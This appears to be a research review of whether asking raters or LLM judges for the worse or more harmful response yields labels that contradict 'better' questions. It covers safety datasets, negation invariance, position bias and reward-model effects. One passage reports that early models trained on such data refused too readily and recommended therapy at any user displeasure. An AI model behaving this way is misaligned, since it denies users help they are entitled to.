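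This test separates the two explanations better than Shafir's design does, because it doesn't rely on finding an unpopular enriched option. But it needs many sets whose features vary independently. In best-worst tasks, people also usually pick the best item first and the worst second, so worst picks may be less consistent only because people are tired or have stopped paying attention.

*Two for the price of one*, a health economics paper, compares three ways of getting more than one answer from each set of options: picking the best and then the worst, picking the best and then the next best, and ranking them all. In the best-worst task, the first picks were consistent and efficient, but the second picks, where people chose the worst option, performed worst of all. People who picked a next-best option were also answering for the second time, so fatigue alone probably doesn't explain the difference.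 Asking for the worst seems to have made the answers less informative, as we would expect if rejecting is noisier than choosing.

The same comparison found that preferences differed between first and second picks, which noise alone would not produce. But it warns about these differences in second picks generally, including next-best ones, so it is better evidence that people weigh features differently after their first pick than that the word "worst" changes the weights. If researchers still want a second answer, the study recommends asking for the next best or a ranking instead of the worst.

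Best-worst scores can also hide the pattern that Shafir looked for. Suppose that 40% of raters pick a long, flawed response as the best of four and 40% pick it as the worst, while 5% pick a bland response as the best and 5% as the worst. Both responses score zero. Unlike a choose-plus-reject sum of more than 100 for two options, the long response's percentages need not involve any inconsistency, because some raters may love it and others hate it. To tell disagreement between raters from a mismatch between questions, researchers have to estimate the two sets of weights separately for groups of raters with similar tastes.

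## How do human raters answer when asked for the worse, or the less harmful, response?

Developers seldom ask raters for the worse of two responses. The best-known exception is the red-teaming task in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, where Bai and colleagues asked for "the more harmful (i.e. worse) response". Anthropic had to reverse these answers before training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a related Anthropic paper, confirms that it did, since the model trained on such picks gives more harmful responses lower scores. A mistake at this step can train a model toward the wrong behavior. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a bug flipped a sign and taught the language model GPT-2 to write fluent but negative text.

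Even careful readers can forget that raters did not click on the "chosen" responses in the harmlessness data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit of the data, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) correctly report that raters had to identify the most harmful response. Later they write that raters selected the less harmful one, and that they preferred a failing response to a toxic one. The two descriptions are equivalent only if raters asked for the less harmful response would pick the one they left unpicked when asked for the more harmful.

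In early versions of the task, Anthropic asked red-teamers to pick the least harmful response while they were trying to provoke harmful ones. Bai and colleagues report that some red-teamers found this confusing and that it often led to errors in the data. Anthropic later reversed the question, so this is a rare report of the same task asked both ways, but it appears in a footnote without numbers. It also doesn't fit the idea that asking for the worse response is what confuses people. Here, asking for the better response confused them, probably because it conflicted with their goal of provoking harmful ones.

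According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe behaviour and then selected the safest response, following written guidelines. The same task had confused Anthropic's raters. At Peking University, the guidelines that Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) reprint in *PKU-SafeRLHF* also tell annotators to mark which of two responses is safer. The researchers then use the data to train a cost model, a reward model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses, so its formula lists the more harmful response as the winner. Anthropic reverses its labels in the other direction, treating "more harmful" answers as choices of the safer response.

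Outside safety work, raters are nearly always asked which response is better. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) told raters to "decide which response is better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gave them six options, all containing the word "better", from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive. If choosing and rejecting produce different labels, the difference probably affects safety data most, because that is where developers use both kinds of question.

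### More helpful and less harmful

The Peking group collects two labels for each pair, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other follows the instruction more completely and is better structured. Annotators should mark the second as more helpful and the first as more harmless.

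Such conflicts are common in this kind of data. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same group, has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for 361,903 pairs. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that the two labels favour different responses in more than half of the pairs.

The true conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may be stronger than the labels show, because the labels are noisy. Two BeaverTails raters agreed on the more helpful response 62.4% of the time and on the more harmless one 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If errors are equally likely on every pair, these rates imply that a single rater gives the typical verdict only about 74% of the time. A helpfulness label and a harmlessness label, each from a single rater, would then conflict in only about 61% of pairs even if the more helpful response were always the more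 harmful one, and in about 39% if it never were.

These conflicts can't come from the difference between choosing and rejecting, because annotators ranked the better response first for both labels, on the same pairs, and only the criterion changed. The instructions also encourage these conflicts. Ji and colleagues warn annotators that safety often conflicts with the other qualities, especially when the question is dangerous. The instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, exclude ethics and safety from judgments of helpfulness and give a plain refusal a helpfulness score of zero.

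Projects differ in how they separate helpfulness from harmlessness. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response describes a method, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests consulting an attorney. The annotators marked the warning as both more helpful and more harmless. In another example, about stealing government secrets, both responses explain how to hack in, and the more helpful one is also the more harmful.

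Safety and helpfulness can also improve together. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI had human reviewers judge safety, helpfulness and the overall balance separately. They gave a GPT-5 reasoning model a higher safety score than its predecessor o3 (0.90 against 0.85) and judged its answers more helpful more often than o3's (a win rate of 0.56 against 0.32). The conflict rate is high in BeaverTails because many of the answers in its pairs comply with dangerous requests, so it doesn't apply to response pairs in general.

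A difference in criteria is also the main reason Anthropic's reward models did worse than chance on the kind of data they weren't trained on. Noisy answers to the "more harmful" question could lower accuracy towards 50%, but not well below it.

Models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of data, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model may first classify the conversation and then score the response accordingly, which is possible because a request for a recipe looks different from a request for help with a robbery.

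Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how hard each question is. Dai and colleagues report 69.0% agreement on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when annotators had to combine both in a single judgment. Helpfulness and safety labels seem about equally noisy in their data and in BeaverTails. Agreement is lower on the combined question, probably because annotators weigh the two qualities differently. Asking for the worse response instead of the better one could also change the criterion most easily on this kind of question, since "better" may make annotators think of helpfulness and "worse" may make them think of harm.

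### No direct test

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned human raters to pick either the better or the worse response, or either the more or the less harmful one, from the same pairs of AI responses. The argument that human preference labels depend on which question is asked is therefore an inference from lotteries, custody cases and the other tasks in earlier sections.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks with equivalent wordings into preference datasets, but their own analysis covers inconsistency in general. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that judgments of harm are fragile, but it doesn't show whether they depend on asking for the more or the less harmful response.

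A direct test would also need to allow for ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants answered the same question about the same pairs twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, as would be expected if each person had a fixed 80% chance of picking their favourite each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If they had been asked for the better response the first time and the worse one the second time, about 32% of the comparisons would have produced contradictory answers even if the wording had no effect.

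Suppose that rejecting is noisier and halves the distance from an even split, as it seemed to in the 2021 rerun of Shafir's problems. The chance of keeping the favourite then falls from 80% to 65%, and contradictions rise from 32% to 41%. A study that reported only the 41% would greatly exaggerate the effect of the wording. The 68% is uncertain by at least 5 points either way because it comes from ten people and 75 comparisons.

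Asking separate groups the two questions and adding the percentages who choose and reject the same response avoids this problem, because noise that affects both questions equally leaves the sum at 100. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required three to five people to judge each pair, and a similar project could ask some of them the reversed question at little extra cost. If the researchers identified the enriched response in each pair beforehand and the answers were independent, about 1,800 answers to each question would put an average sum of 105 three standard errors above 100.

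### One pair, four questions

In an invented example for such an experiment, a user asks how to remove black mould from bathroom tiles. One response declines to advise on cleaning chemicals and suggests hiring a professional. The other explains how to scrub, rinse and dry the tiles, and recommends gloves and an open window. It then suggests adding vinegar to bleach for stubborn patches, which would release chlorine gas.

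The detailed answer is the enriched option on both criteria. Its instructions make it more helpful, but its bad advice makes it less helpful. The gloves and the open window make it safer, but the gas makes it more dangerous. As with the election pair, a consistent rater could pick it as both more helpful and more harmful.

The table applies the formula from the section on rival explanations, with the same weights, to four separate groups of raters. When the question asks for the worse response, the compatibility account counts bad features twice as much, and the noisy rejection account counts all differences half as much. For compatibility, the detailed answer has 3 points of extra good and 1.5 of extra bad on helpfulness, and 0.6 points of extra good and 3 of extra bad on harm. For noisy rejection, it is better by 1.5 points on helpfulness and worse by 1.5 on harm. The numbers are chosen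 so that both accounts start from the same shares for "more helpful" and "less harmful".

| Question | Pick the detailed answer, under compatibility | Pick the detailed answer, under noisy rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 86% | 86% |
| Which is less helpful? | 35% | 29% |
| **Sum for helpfulness** | **121** | **115** |
| Which is less harmful? | 14% | 14% |
| Which is more harmful? | 99% | 71% |
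| **Sum for harm** | **113** | **85** |

The harm questions can separate the two accounts, but the helpfulness questions can't, since both accounts predict a sum above 100 for them. When the criterion is harm, the detailed answer is an unpopular enriched option, which Ganzach says a proper test needs. Safety data should contain many such pairs, because a refusal is often paired with a long, flawed answer. *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

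In this example, reversing the question changes the margin but not the winner. The detailed answer is still judged more helpful, and the refusal less harmful. Labels from the "less harmful" question would put the refusal's score 1.8 points ahead. Labels from the "more harmful" question would put it 4.2 points ahead under compatibility but only 0.9 under noisy rejection.

Both predictions assume that "less harmful" works like a choosing question because it points to the better response. But raters may instead respond to the word "harmful", which appears in both questions, and look for danger either way. If so, bad features would get the same weight under both questions, and compatibility would predict a sum close to 100. Downs and Shafir switched between opposite words, such as "confident" and "insecure", so each of their questions could bring different features to mind.

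"Less harmful" may also be the harder of the two harm questions. A rater has to find the harmful response and then pick the other one, and a hurried rater may click on the harmful one by mistake. If we swap the noise in the table between the two questions, 29% would pick the detailed answer as less harmful and 86% as more harmful. These sum to 115, almost the same as under compatibility, so an experiment would need practice questions with obvious answers, like the ones Chen used, to measure how often people misread each wording. "Less helpful" is a simpler case because it contains the word "less" and also asks for the worse response, both of which make it the harder helpfulness question.

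### How AI responses differ from Shafir's options

Participants in Shafir's custody case read five short facts about each parent and could take in all ten at a glance. An AI response may run to several paragraphs, so a rater first has to find its good and bad features. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracks how people read a pair of responses while deciding which is more helpful. In one pair, about flavourings for beef patties, one response includes an odd remark about mayonnaise being "used as a weapon". The rater seems to have focused on this remark, but the response still won. If asked for the less helpful response, the rater might have picked the same one.

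With long texts, the question could change what people read as well as how they weigh it. A rater looking for the worse response might stop at the first serious error and never reach the useful part, which would make the effect larger than in Shafir's problems. The eye-tracking studies of flights and short descriptions found almost no difference in what people read, but those people had much less to read.

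Experience probably removes one source of noise in rejection, because people who answer the same question all day should rarely misread it. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators, who saw suggested labels from GPT-4. The project inspected their work in several rounds and sent back batches that fell below set standards. However, inspection can't remove a habit that annotators and inspectors share. If everyone reads "helpful" as "informative", they will agree with one another and pass a reversal test too.

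Anthropic relied on crowdworkers and checked their writing more than their labels. Its researchers agreed with the workers' labels on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. The "more helpful" and "more harmful" labels also came from partly different raters, as well as from different prompts. A group of around 30 selected workers regularly received the high-priority tasks, while a larger group worked less regularly and mainly did red-teaming.

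Written criteria should weaken the compatibility effect. Ji and colleagues' guidelines for helpfulness put accuracy first, followed by the amount of relevant information and how well the response follows instructions. If annotators apply this order strictly, the more accurate response wins however the question is worded. In the mould example, the false advice about vinegar should count against the detailed answer under both helpfulness questions. Anthropic's looser instructions give annotators more freedom to weigh a response's qualities differently depending on the question. If compatibility matters at all, we expect it to matter more in Anthropic's data than in Ji and colleagues'.

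Asking raters for reasons may also help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters to justify each answer in one or two sentences. The gap between choosing and rejecting disappeared in Chen's experiment where people thought aloud, though Chen also corrected those who misread the task.

The last difference is that "Which is worse?" suggests that both responses are bad, and "Which is less harmful?" suggests that both are harmful. Shafir's questions about awarding or denying custody had no such implication. A rater who accepts that suggestion may look harder for faults, or may give up on a pair in which both responses seem fine.

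In safety data, even the "chosen" response is often harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the "chosen" responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data and found that 43.7% were harmful and 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a proper answer. Just 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini flagged 82.2% of the "chosen" responses in *PKU-SafeRLHF* as unsafe. The annotators had marked the safer of two responses, even when both were unsafe. For such pairs, "which is more harmful?" may be the easier question, since people in earlier experiments felt more certain when rejecting one of two bad options than when choosing the better one.

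Helpfulness datasets tend to exclude pairs of bad responses. Anthropic told raters to use the buttons near the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, and then discarded the weakest preferences. Under Ji and colleagues' guidelines, a helpfulness comparison is invalid if both responses are inaccurate. If asking for the worse response made raters more critical, they might use the middle buttons or mark comparisons invalid more often. The wording would then affect which pairs enter the dataset, even if it never changed which response a rater picked.

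Anthropic's choice of question also meant that later turns rarely contained a good way to handle a dangerous request, because red-teamers continued from the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues write that models could learn from the data what not to do, but not what to do instead. Refusing was enough to score well, and some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for something more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They advise others to have raters mainly pick the response that moves the conversation in a better direction. That task had confused their own red-teamers, and they say it will need clearer instructions.

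## Do language models contradict themselves when asked which response is worse?

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to compare responses. These models, known as LLM judges, are much easier to test than people. A judge can answer "which is better?" and "which is worse?" about the same pair in separate conversations, so its first answer can't influence its second.

*Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2022 paper, describes the best-known early project to train on preference labels from a language model. The model compared pairs of responses to red-teaming prompts, using one of 16 written principles each time. Several of these principles asked for the "less harmful" response. The model's labels replaced harmlessness labels from human raters, who had picked the more harmful response. Anthropic therefore changed both the labeller and the direction of the question,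 so a difference between the two sets of labels could come from either change.

### Ten models and three reversed questions

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, put both versions of a question to ten models. They measured negation invariance, the share of comparisons in which a judge reverses its answer, as it should, when the question is reversed. Let B(i, j) be the item that the judge picks as better when item i comes first and item j second, and W(i, j) the item that it picks as worse. For a set of N items,

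negation invariance = (number of comparisons where W(i, j) differs from B(i, j)) ÷ N(N − 1)

Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so 16 summaries of the same text give 240 comparisons.

In the first of three tasks, the judge picked which of two summaries had "better coherence" or "worse coherence". In the second, it picked which of two documents was "more relevant" or "less relevant" to a query. In the third, it answered yes or no when asked whether one event in a short story happened "later" or "earlier" than another. The prompts in the appendix show that Liu and colleagues changed only the direction of the question and kept the criterion and the order of the items the same, so a consistent judge should not pick the same summary or document both times. In the events task, however, the right answer to both questions is "no" if the two events happen at the same time, and the formula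 would count that as a failure.

| Model | Summaries | Summaries, with written reasoning | Documents | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% | 49.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0% | 40.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 61.2% | 79.1% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.2% | 58.0% | 82.1% | 76.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 74.1% | 74.0% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.1% | 43.0% | 39.4% | 73.3% |
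| Phi-3-medium | 78.1% | 58.9% | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 81.3% | 88.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 84.9% | 82.8% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Deepseek-chat-v2 had the highest score on every task when it answered directly, but it still contradicted itself on about one in seven summary comparisons. Llama-3-8B contradicted itself on more than half of them.

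Liu and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before answering. Across the 30 combinations of model and task, negation invariance rose in 14 and fell in 16. The average fell from 71% to 64% for summaries and from 78% to 73% for documents, and rose from 72% to 76% for events. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may lead a model to apply different standards to different comparisons. These models were much weaker at reasoning than current ones, so the result may not hold today.

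### What the score can hide

A judge that answers at random reverses its answer half the time, so Llama-3-8B's 48.9% on summaries is no better than guessing. The same score can have very different causes, most of them unrelated to how a judge weighs good and bad features. The table shows six imaginary judges that see each pair in both orders. The last column gives the choose-plus-reject sum for the enriched response.

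| Judge | Negation invariance | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed ranking and always reverses its answer | 100% | 100 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 100 |
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 100 |
| Always picks the first as better and the second as worse | 100% | 100 |
| Ignores the word "worse" and picks its favourite, which is the enriched response in 60% of pairs | 0% | 120 |
| Picks the enriched response under both questions in 20% of pairs, and is otherwise consistent | 80% | 120 |

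Only the last judge behaves as compatibility predicts. The third judge has position bias, a tendency to pick a response because of where it appears. It contradicts itself in every comparison, but its sum is still exactly 100 because the enriched response comes first in half of them. The fourth judge gets a perfect score without reading either response.

Llama-2-13B seems to have behaved partly like the fourth judge. Its negation invariance on summaries was 84.0%, one of the highest, but when Liu and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, it picked the same one as better only 59.3% of the time and followed position the other 40.7%. It failed to reverse its answer when asked for the worse summary in only 16.0% of comparisons, so in at least 24.7% it must have favoured one position when asked for the better summary and the other when asked for the worse. It agreed with human raters on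 58.3% of pairs, compared with 67.8% for Llama-3-8B, which had the lowest negation invariance.

Llama-3-8B's score could come from position bias on just one of the two questions. If a judge compares the summaries properly when asked for the better one but always answers "A" when asked for the worse one, it will reverse its answer about half the time. Phi-3-mini's 39.4% on documents is too low to be explained by guessing, but it could come from position bias on both questions or from ignoring the word "less".

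Position bias persists in much newer models. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two baby names they preferred, and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name 82% of the time. If it favoured the first name just as strongly when asked which it liked less, it would pick that name under both questions in at least 64% of comparisons, so its negation invariance could be at most 36%. Baby names are an extreme case, since neither name is really better.

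Larger models do better on more substantial comparisons, though not perfectly. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had judges compare pairs of research ideas in both orders. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict stayed the same in at least 89.0% of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same in at least 80.3% on those criteria, but in only 72.3% to 76.0% on significance and clarity. Even if such a judge interpreted the word "worse" correctly, the order of the responses could make it contradict itself on a noticeable share of pairs.

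A judge's position bias may also differ between the two questions. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) gave six small judges pairs of reading passages and pairs of student essays. Among the pairs where GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text in 97% of the passage pairs but only 3% of the essay pairs. The two tasks used different texts and different questions, so either could have reversed the bias. In Blumer and colleagues' experiment, 50 paraphrases of the same question produced different degrees of position bias on the same items. In *mimeo* (2026), Grok 4.6's agreement with itself after a swap ranged from 60% to 93%, depending on the experiment and the criterion. Ties count as verdicts there, so chance agreement isn't necessarily 50%.

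Most of these changes happen when two texts are close in quality. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the passage pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini often changed their verdicts on pairs they had scored nearly equally. Contradictions between "better" and "worse" should also be most common on close pairs, whatever causes them. Shafir expected his effect to be mild when one option was clearly superior, so finding contradictions mainly on close pairs would not show whether compatibility or position bias caused them.

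Asking both questions with the responses in both orders is more informative, because it gives four answers for each pair. If a judge picks whichever response comes first all four times, the cause is position. If it picks the same response all four times regardless of order, position can't be the cause, but the judge may have misread "worse" or weighed the features differently. Pairs with an unpopular enriched response can distinguish these two explanations. A judge that ignores "worse" will pick the plain response for both questions, because that is its favourite, while compatibility predicts that it will sometimes pick the enriched one for both. Liu and colleagues' formula averages over these patterns.

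### Training on reversed questions

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B to be more consistent, using human comparisons of summaries. They first flipped 10% of the labels to simulate mistakes. They then ranked the summaries of each text by wins minus losses and used the rankings to produce a larger set of labels that never contradicted one another. For the last version, they also added the reversed question about every pair, with the opposite answer.

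| Version of Llama-3-8B | Agrees with human label | Same answer after order swap | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 64.3% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Trained on the noisy labels | 70.3% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Trained on the cleaned and extended labels | 70.1% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Trained on those labels and reversed questions | 69.7% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on ordinary questions made the model much less sensitive to order and slightly better at predicting human labels, but it didn't help with reversed questions. In the third row, position can explain at most 8.8% of the answers to the "better" question, yet the model failed to reverse its answer in 39.2% of comparisons. Most of these failures must therefore have come from how it answered the reversed question. It might have misread that question, picked by position only when answering it, or weighed the summaries'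 features differently than it did for the "better" question.

Adding reversed questions raised negation invariance by 27 points and lowered agreement with human labels by less than half a point. The reversed examples also doubled the training set, but the extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the earlier doubling had no effect on negation invariance.

This shows that a developer can train a model to give complementary answers. It doesn't show that the earlier answers were wrong, because Liu and colleagues created the reversed labels by assuming complementarity. If people's choices of the better and worse summary aren't always complementary, the training would remove that difference from the judge without anyone having measured it. The training would make the answers complementary whether the model had misread a word or weighed features differently for the two questions,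 so we can't infer the cause from its success.

### Does asking for the worse answer improve accuracy?

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP* (Goal-Reversed Prompting), recommend asking judges for the worse answer because they found that judges were more accurate that way. They used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not. GPT-4o wrote the answers in 350 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet those in another 270. A judge got credit for a pair only if it identified the correct answer when the two were shown in either order.

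Under the detailed instructions, the judge had to write its own answer first, then look for mistakes in the other two. Under the short instructions, it only had to give a verdict. In each cell, the first figure is the score when the judge had to pick the better answer, and the second is the score when it had to pick the worse one.

| Judge | Detailed instructions, 350 pairs | Short instructions, 350 pairs | Detailed instructions, 270 pairs |
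|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% → 66.2% | 47.1% → 51.4% | 52.2% → 53.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% → 59.4% | 47.8% → 52.6% | 52.6% → 58.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% → 66.0% | 48.6% → 53.1% | 42.2% → 44.1% |

All nine scores rose, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Song and colleagues mark Claude's baselines for the detailed instructions as re-evaluated results from an earlier study, so those two comparisons may differ in more than the reversed question. They report no significance tests. Some scores also don't match the number of pairs they should be based on. For example, Gemini's 47.78% with short instructions doesn't correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 350, but it does match 129 out of 270. Its two scores in the last column, 52.57% and 58.57%, are impossible with 270 pairs but match 184 and 205 out of 350. Song and colleagues may have mixed up the two sets of pairs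 in Gemini's results.

GPT-4o's results look more reliable, though one of its scores also doesn't correspond to a whole number of pairs. With detailed instructions, it gained about 15 pairs out of 350. Because the judge saw the same pairs under both questions, the significance of this gain depends on how many pairs changed between right and wrong in either direction. By the usual test for paired data, a net gain of 15 is significant if no more than 57 pairs changed. Gemini's gain of 8 pairs with detailed instructions would be significant only if no more than 16 changed.

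Song and colleagues don't report that number or how often the two questions led to different verdicts on the same pair. We would need the second figure to know whether the labels match. A judge can become more accurate overall while contradicting itself on many pairs. GPT-4o could have been right under both questions on anywhere from 28% to 62% of the pairs.

The higher scores fit compatibility better than noisy rejection, which predicts that judges make more errors when asked for the worse answer. In JudgeBench, the two answers usually differ by a mistake in one of them, so giving mistakes more weight should help a judge find the correct one. When the flawed response is also the more useful one, the extra weight could make the judge pick a different winner.

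Position bias is another possible explanation. A judge that guessed at random would be right in both orders 25% of the time, while one that always picked the first answer would score zero. Claude 3 Haiku (16.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (23.4%), both older models, scored below 25% on the ordinary question. If the reversed instructions made a judge less sensitive to order, its score would rise without any change in how it weighed the features of the answers.

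The set of permitted answers may have mattered too. The reversed instructions allow only two verdicts, that A is worse or that B is worse. Song and colleagues count ties as wrong, which suggests that some of the other instructions allowed them. If a judge could declare a tie only when asked for the better answer, ties would lower its score only on that question. After giving its verdict, the judge must also write a code that ranks the better answer above the worse one. Having to name the loser and then the winner might catch some misreadings.

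### A reversed template that went wrong

*JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how LLM judges respond to rewording, originally included a reversed question. In most of its fact-checking templates, "yes" meant that a statement was accurate. One template was for checking whether the response contained factual errors, so "no" meant that it was accurate. The benchmark compared the raw answers, so a judge that answered both questions correctly appeared to contradict itself.

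Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, describe this as a defect in their earlier version, which they have withdrawn. They noticed that the rate of apparent contradictions was almost identical for every judge, which suggested that the fault lay in the benchmark, not the models. The current version has no reversed templates, so it offers no evidence on negation invariance, and the old figures aren't valid evidence either. Anyone who tests reversed questions has to convert the answers to a common scale before comparing them.

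The current version does show how much ordinary rewording affects verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same question twice and then a paraphrase, to separate the effect of wording from the judges' inconsistency on identical prompts. When picking the better of two responses, judges repeated their verdict 4.5 percentage points less often on average when the question was paraphrased than when it was identical. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict on 98.8% of repeated questions and 96.9% of paraphrased ones, and Kimi K3 did so on 99.2% and 96.5%.

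These small losses would make a useful baseline. If Gemini 3.7 Flash had a negation invariance of 80%, general sensitivity to wording could not explain the shortfall, and the reversal itself would probably be responsible. But paraphrases can't reveal position bias the way reversing the question can, because a judge that always picks the first response agrees with itself under any paraphrase.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models with twelve templates and found much less variation when another language model graded the answers than when a program required an exact match. Liu and colleagues' direct prompts allowed only "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", so rigid scoring may have contributed to their results. Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain the whole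 pattern, since the trained versions of Llama-3-8B handled the ordinary question consistently but failed on the reversed one.

### Shafir's custody case on GPT-3.5

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the custody case in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, which reran 14 studies from Many Labs 2. Over 857 runs, the model awarded custody to the parent with more extreme features 95.8% of the time and denied that parent custody 100% of the time. The two rates add up to about 196%, compared with 119% in Shafir's experiment and 93% in Many Labs 2. The effect size was 2.11, about six times that of the original study.

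Noise can't produce this result, but compatibility is only one of the remaining explanations. GPT-3.5 might have ignored the difference between awarding and denying, and named the parent it preferred both times. It might also have picked the second parent whatever the question. In another of the 14 studies, it called itself a conservative in 99.6% of runs, but a liberal in 99.3% when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, so it almost always picked whichever option came last. If Parent B came second in the custody case, the same tendency would give a sum close to 200. Park and colleagues repeated six of the studies with the options reversed, but not the custody case.

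The 857 runs are also less informative than 857 participants would be, because they all came from one model, GPT-3.5, which gave practically the same answer every time in several of the other studies. The model may also have learned about Shafir's result from its training data, though it would then have had to apply it without being prompted to. Testing rewritten versions of the problem, with the parents in both orders, would avoid most of these difficulties.

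### Evidence from newer models

A limited search of research papers found no study that tested a current model for negation invariance or on Shafir's problems. The models that Liu, Song and Park tested are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current judge would behave. Newer models may well misread "worse" far less often, but they could still weigh features differently under the two questions even if they read both correctly.

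The closest recent evidence concerns prices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model read a description of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. For one question, the model had to give the most that the user would pay for a single option. For the other, it saw two options with their prices and had to say how much the second price would have to change to make them equally attractive.

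A model's answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $520 for flight B, which costs $450. A is then worth $100 more than its price and B $70 more, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A. If the model's answer is instead that B could cost $20 more and still match A, that answer favors B, while the earlier estimates favor A.

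Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to average out random variation, then compared the two methods on 48 pairs of offers per model. The methods gave significantly different estimates of how strongly the model preferred an offer in 83% of the pairs for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.8. But the preferred offer clearly changed in only one pair for GPT-5.5 and six for Claude Opus 4.8.

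Neither question asked which offer was worse, so the inconsistency is closer to the old mismatch between choosing lotteries and pricing them. The two questions also require very different calculations, whereas "better" and "worse" require the same comparison. A current model might therefore be more consistent on a reversed question than it was here. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models were more or less consistent than the users they stood in for.

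## What do contradictory labels do to a reward model, and how can they be detected?

A reward model gives each pair of responses a single score gap, so it can't match both sets of labels when the choosing and rejecting questions produce different preferences. For a single pair, training sets the gap so that each response's Bradley-Terry probability of being preferred equals the share of labels favoring it. If half the labels come from each question, that share is the average of the shares under the two questions. The table shows this calculation for two of the invented cases used earlier to compare compatibility with accentuation.

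| Enriched response | Preferred when choosing | Kept when rejecting | Pooled share | Pooled score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 69% (gap 0.80) | 40% (gap −0.40) | 54.6% | 0.18 |
| Accentuation | 77% (gap 1.20) | 65% (gap 0.60) | 70.7% | 0.88 |

Under compatibility, the model learns a near-tie, even though one group clearly prefers the enriched response and the other the plain one. The winner also depends on the mix of questions, since the enriched response would lose if fewer than about 34% of the labels came from the choosing question. Under accentuation, any mix gives a gap between 0.60 and 1.20, so the same response always wins. Compatibility is therefore a greater risk to a reward model's rankings than accentuation, which mainly affects the model's confidence.

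A reward model's confidence may not matter much when the model is used only to pick the best of several responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this requires the right order, not accurate probabilities. The size of the gap between scores does matter when RLHF also penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting point, as it usually does. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard solution, in which training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score / β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, a gap of 1.20 multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 11, and a gap of 0.88 by about 6. A developer could offset a uniform loss of confidence by lowering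 β, but changing β can't restore a ranking that the reward model has lost.

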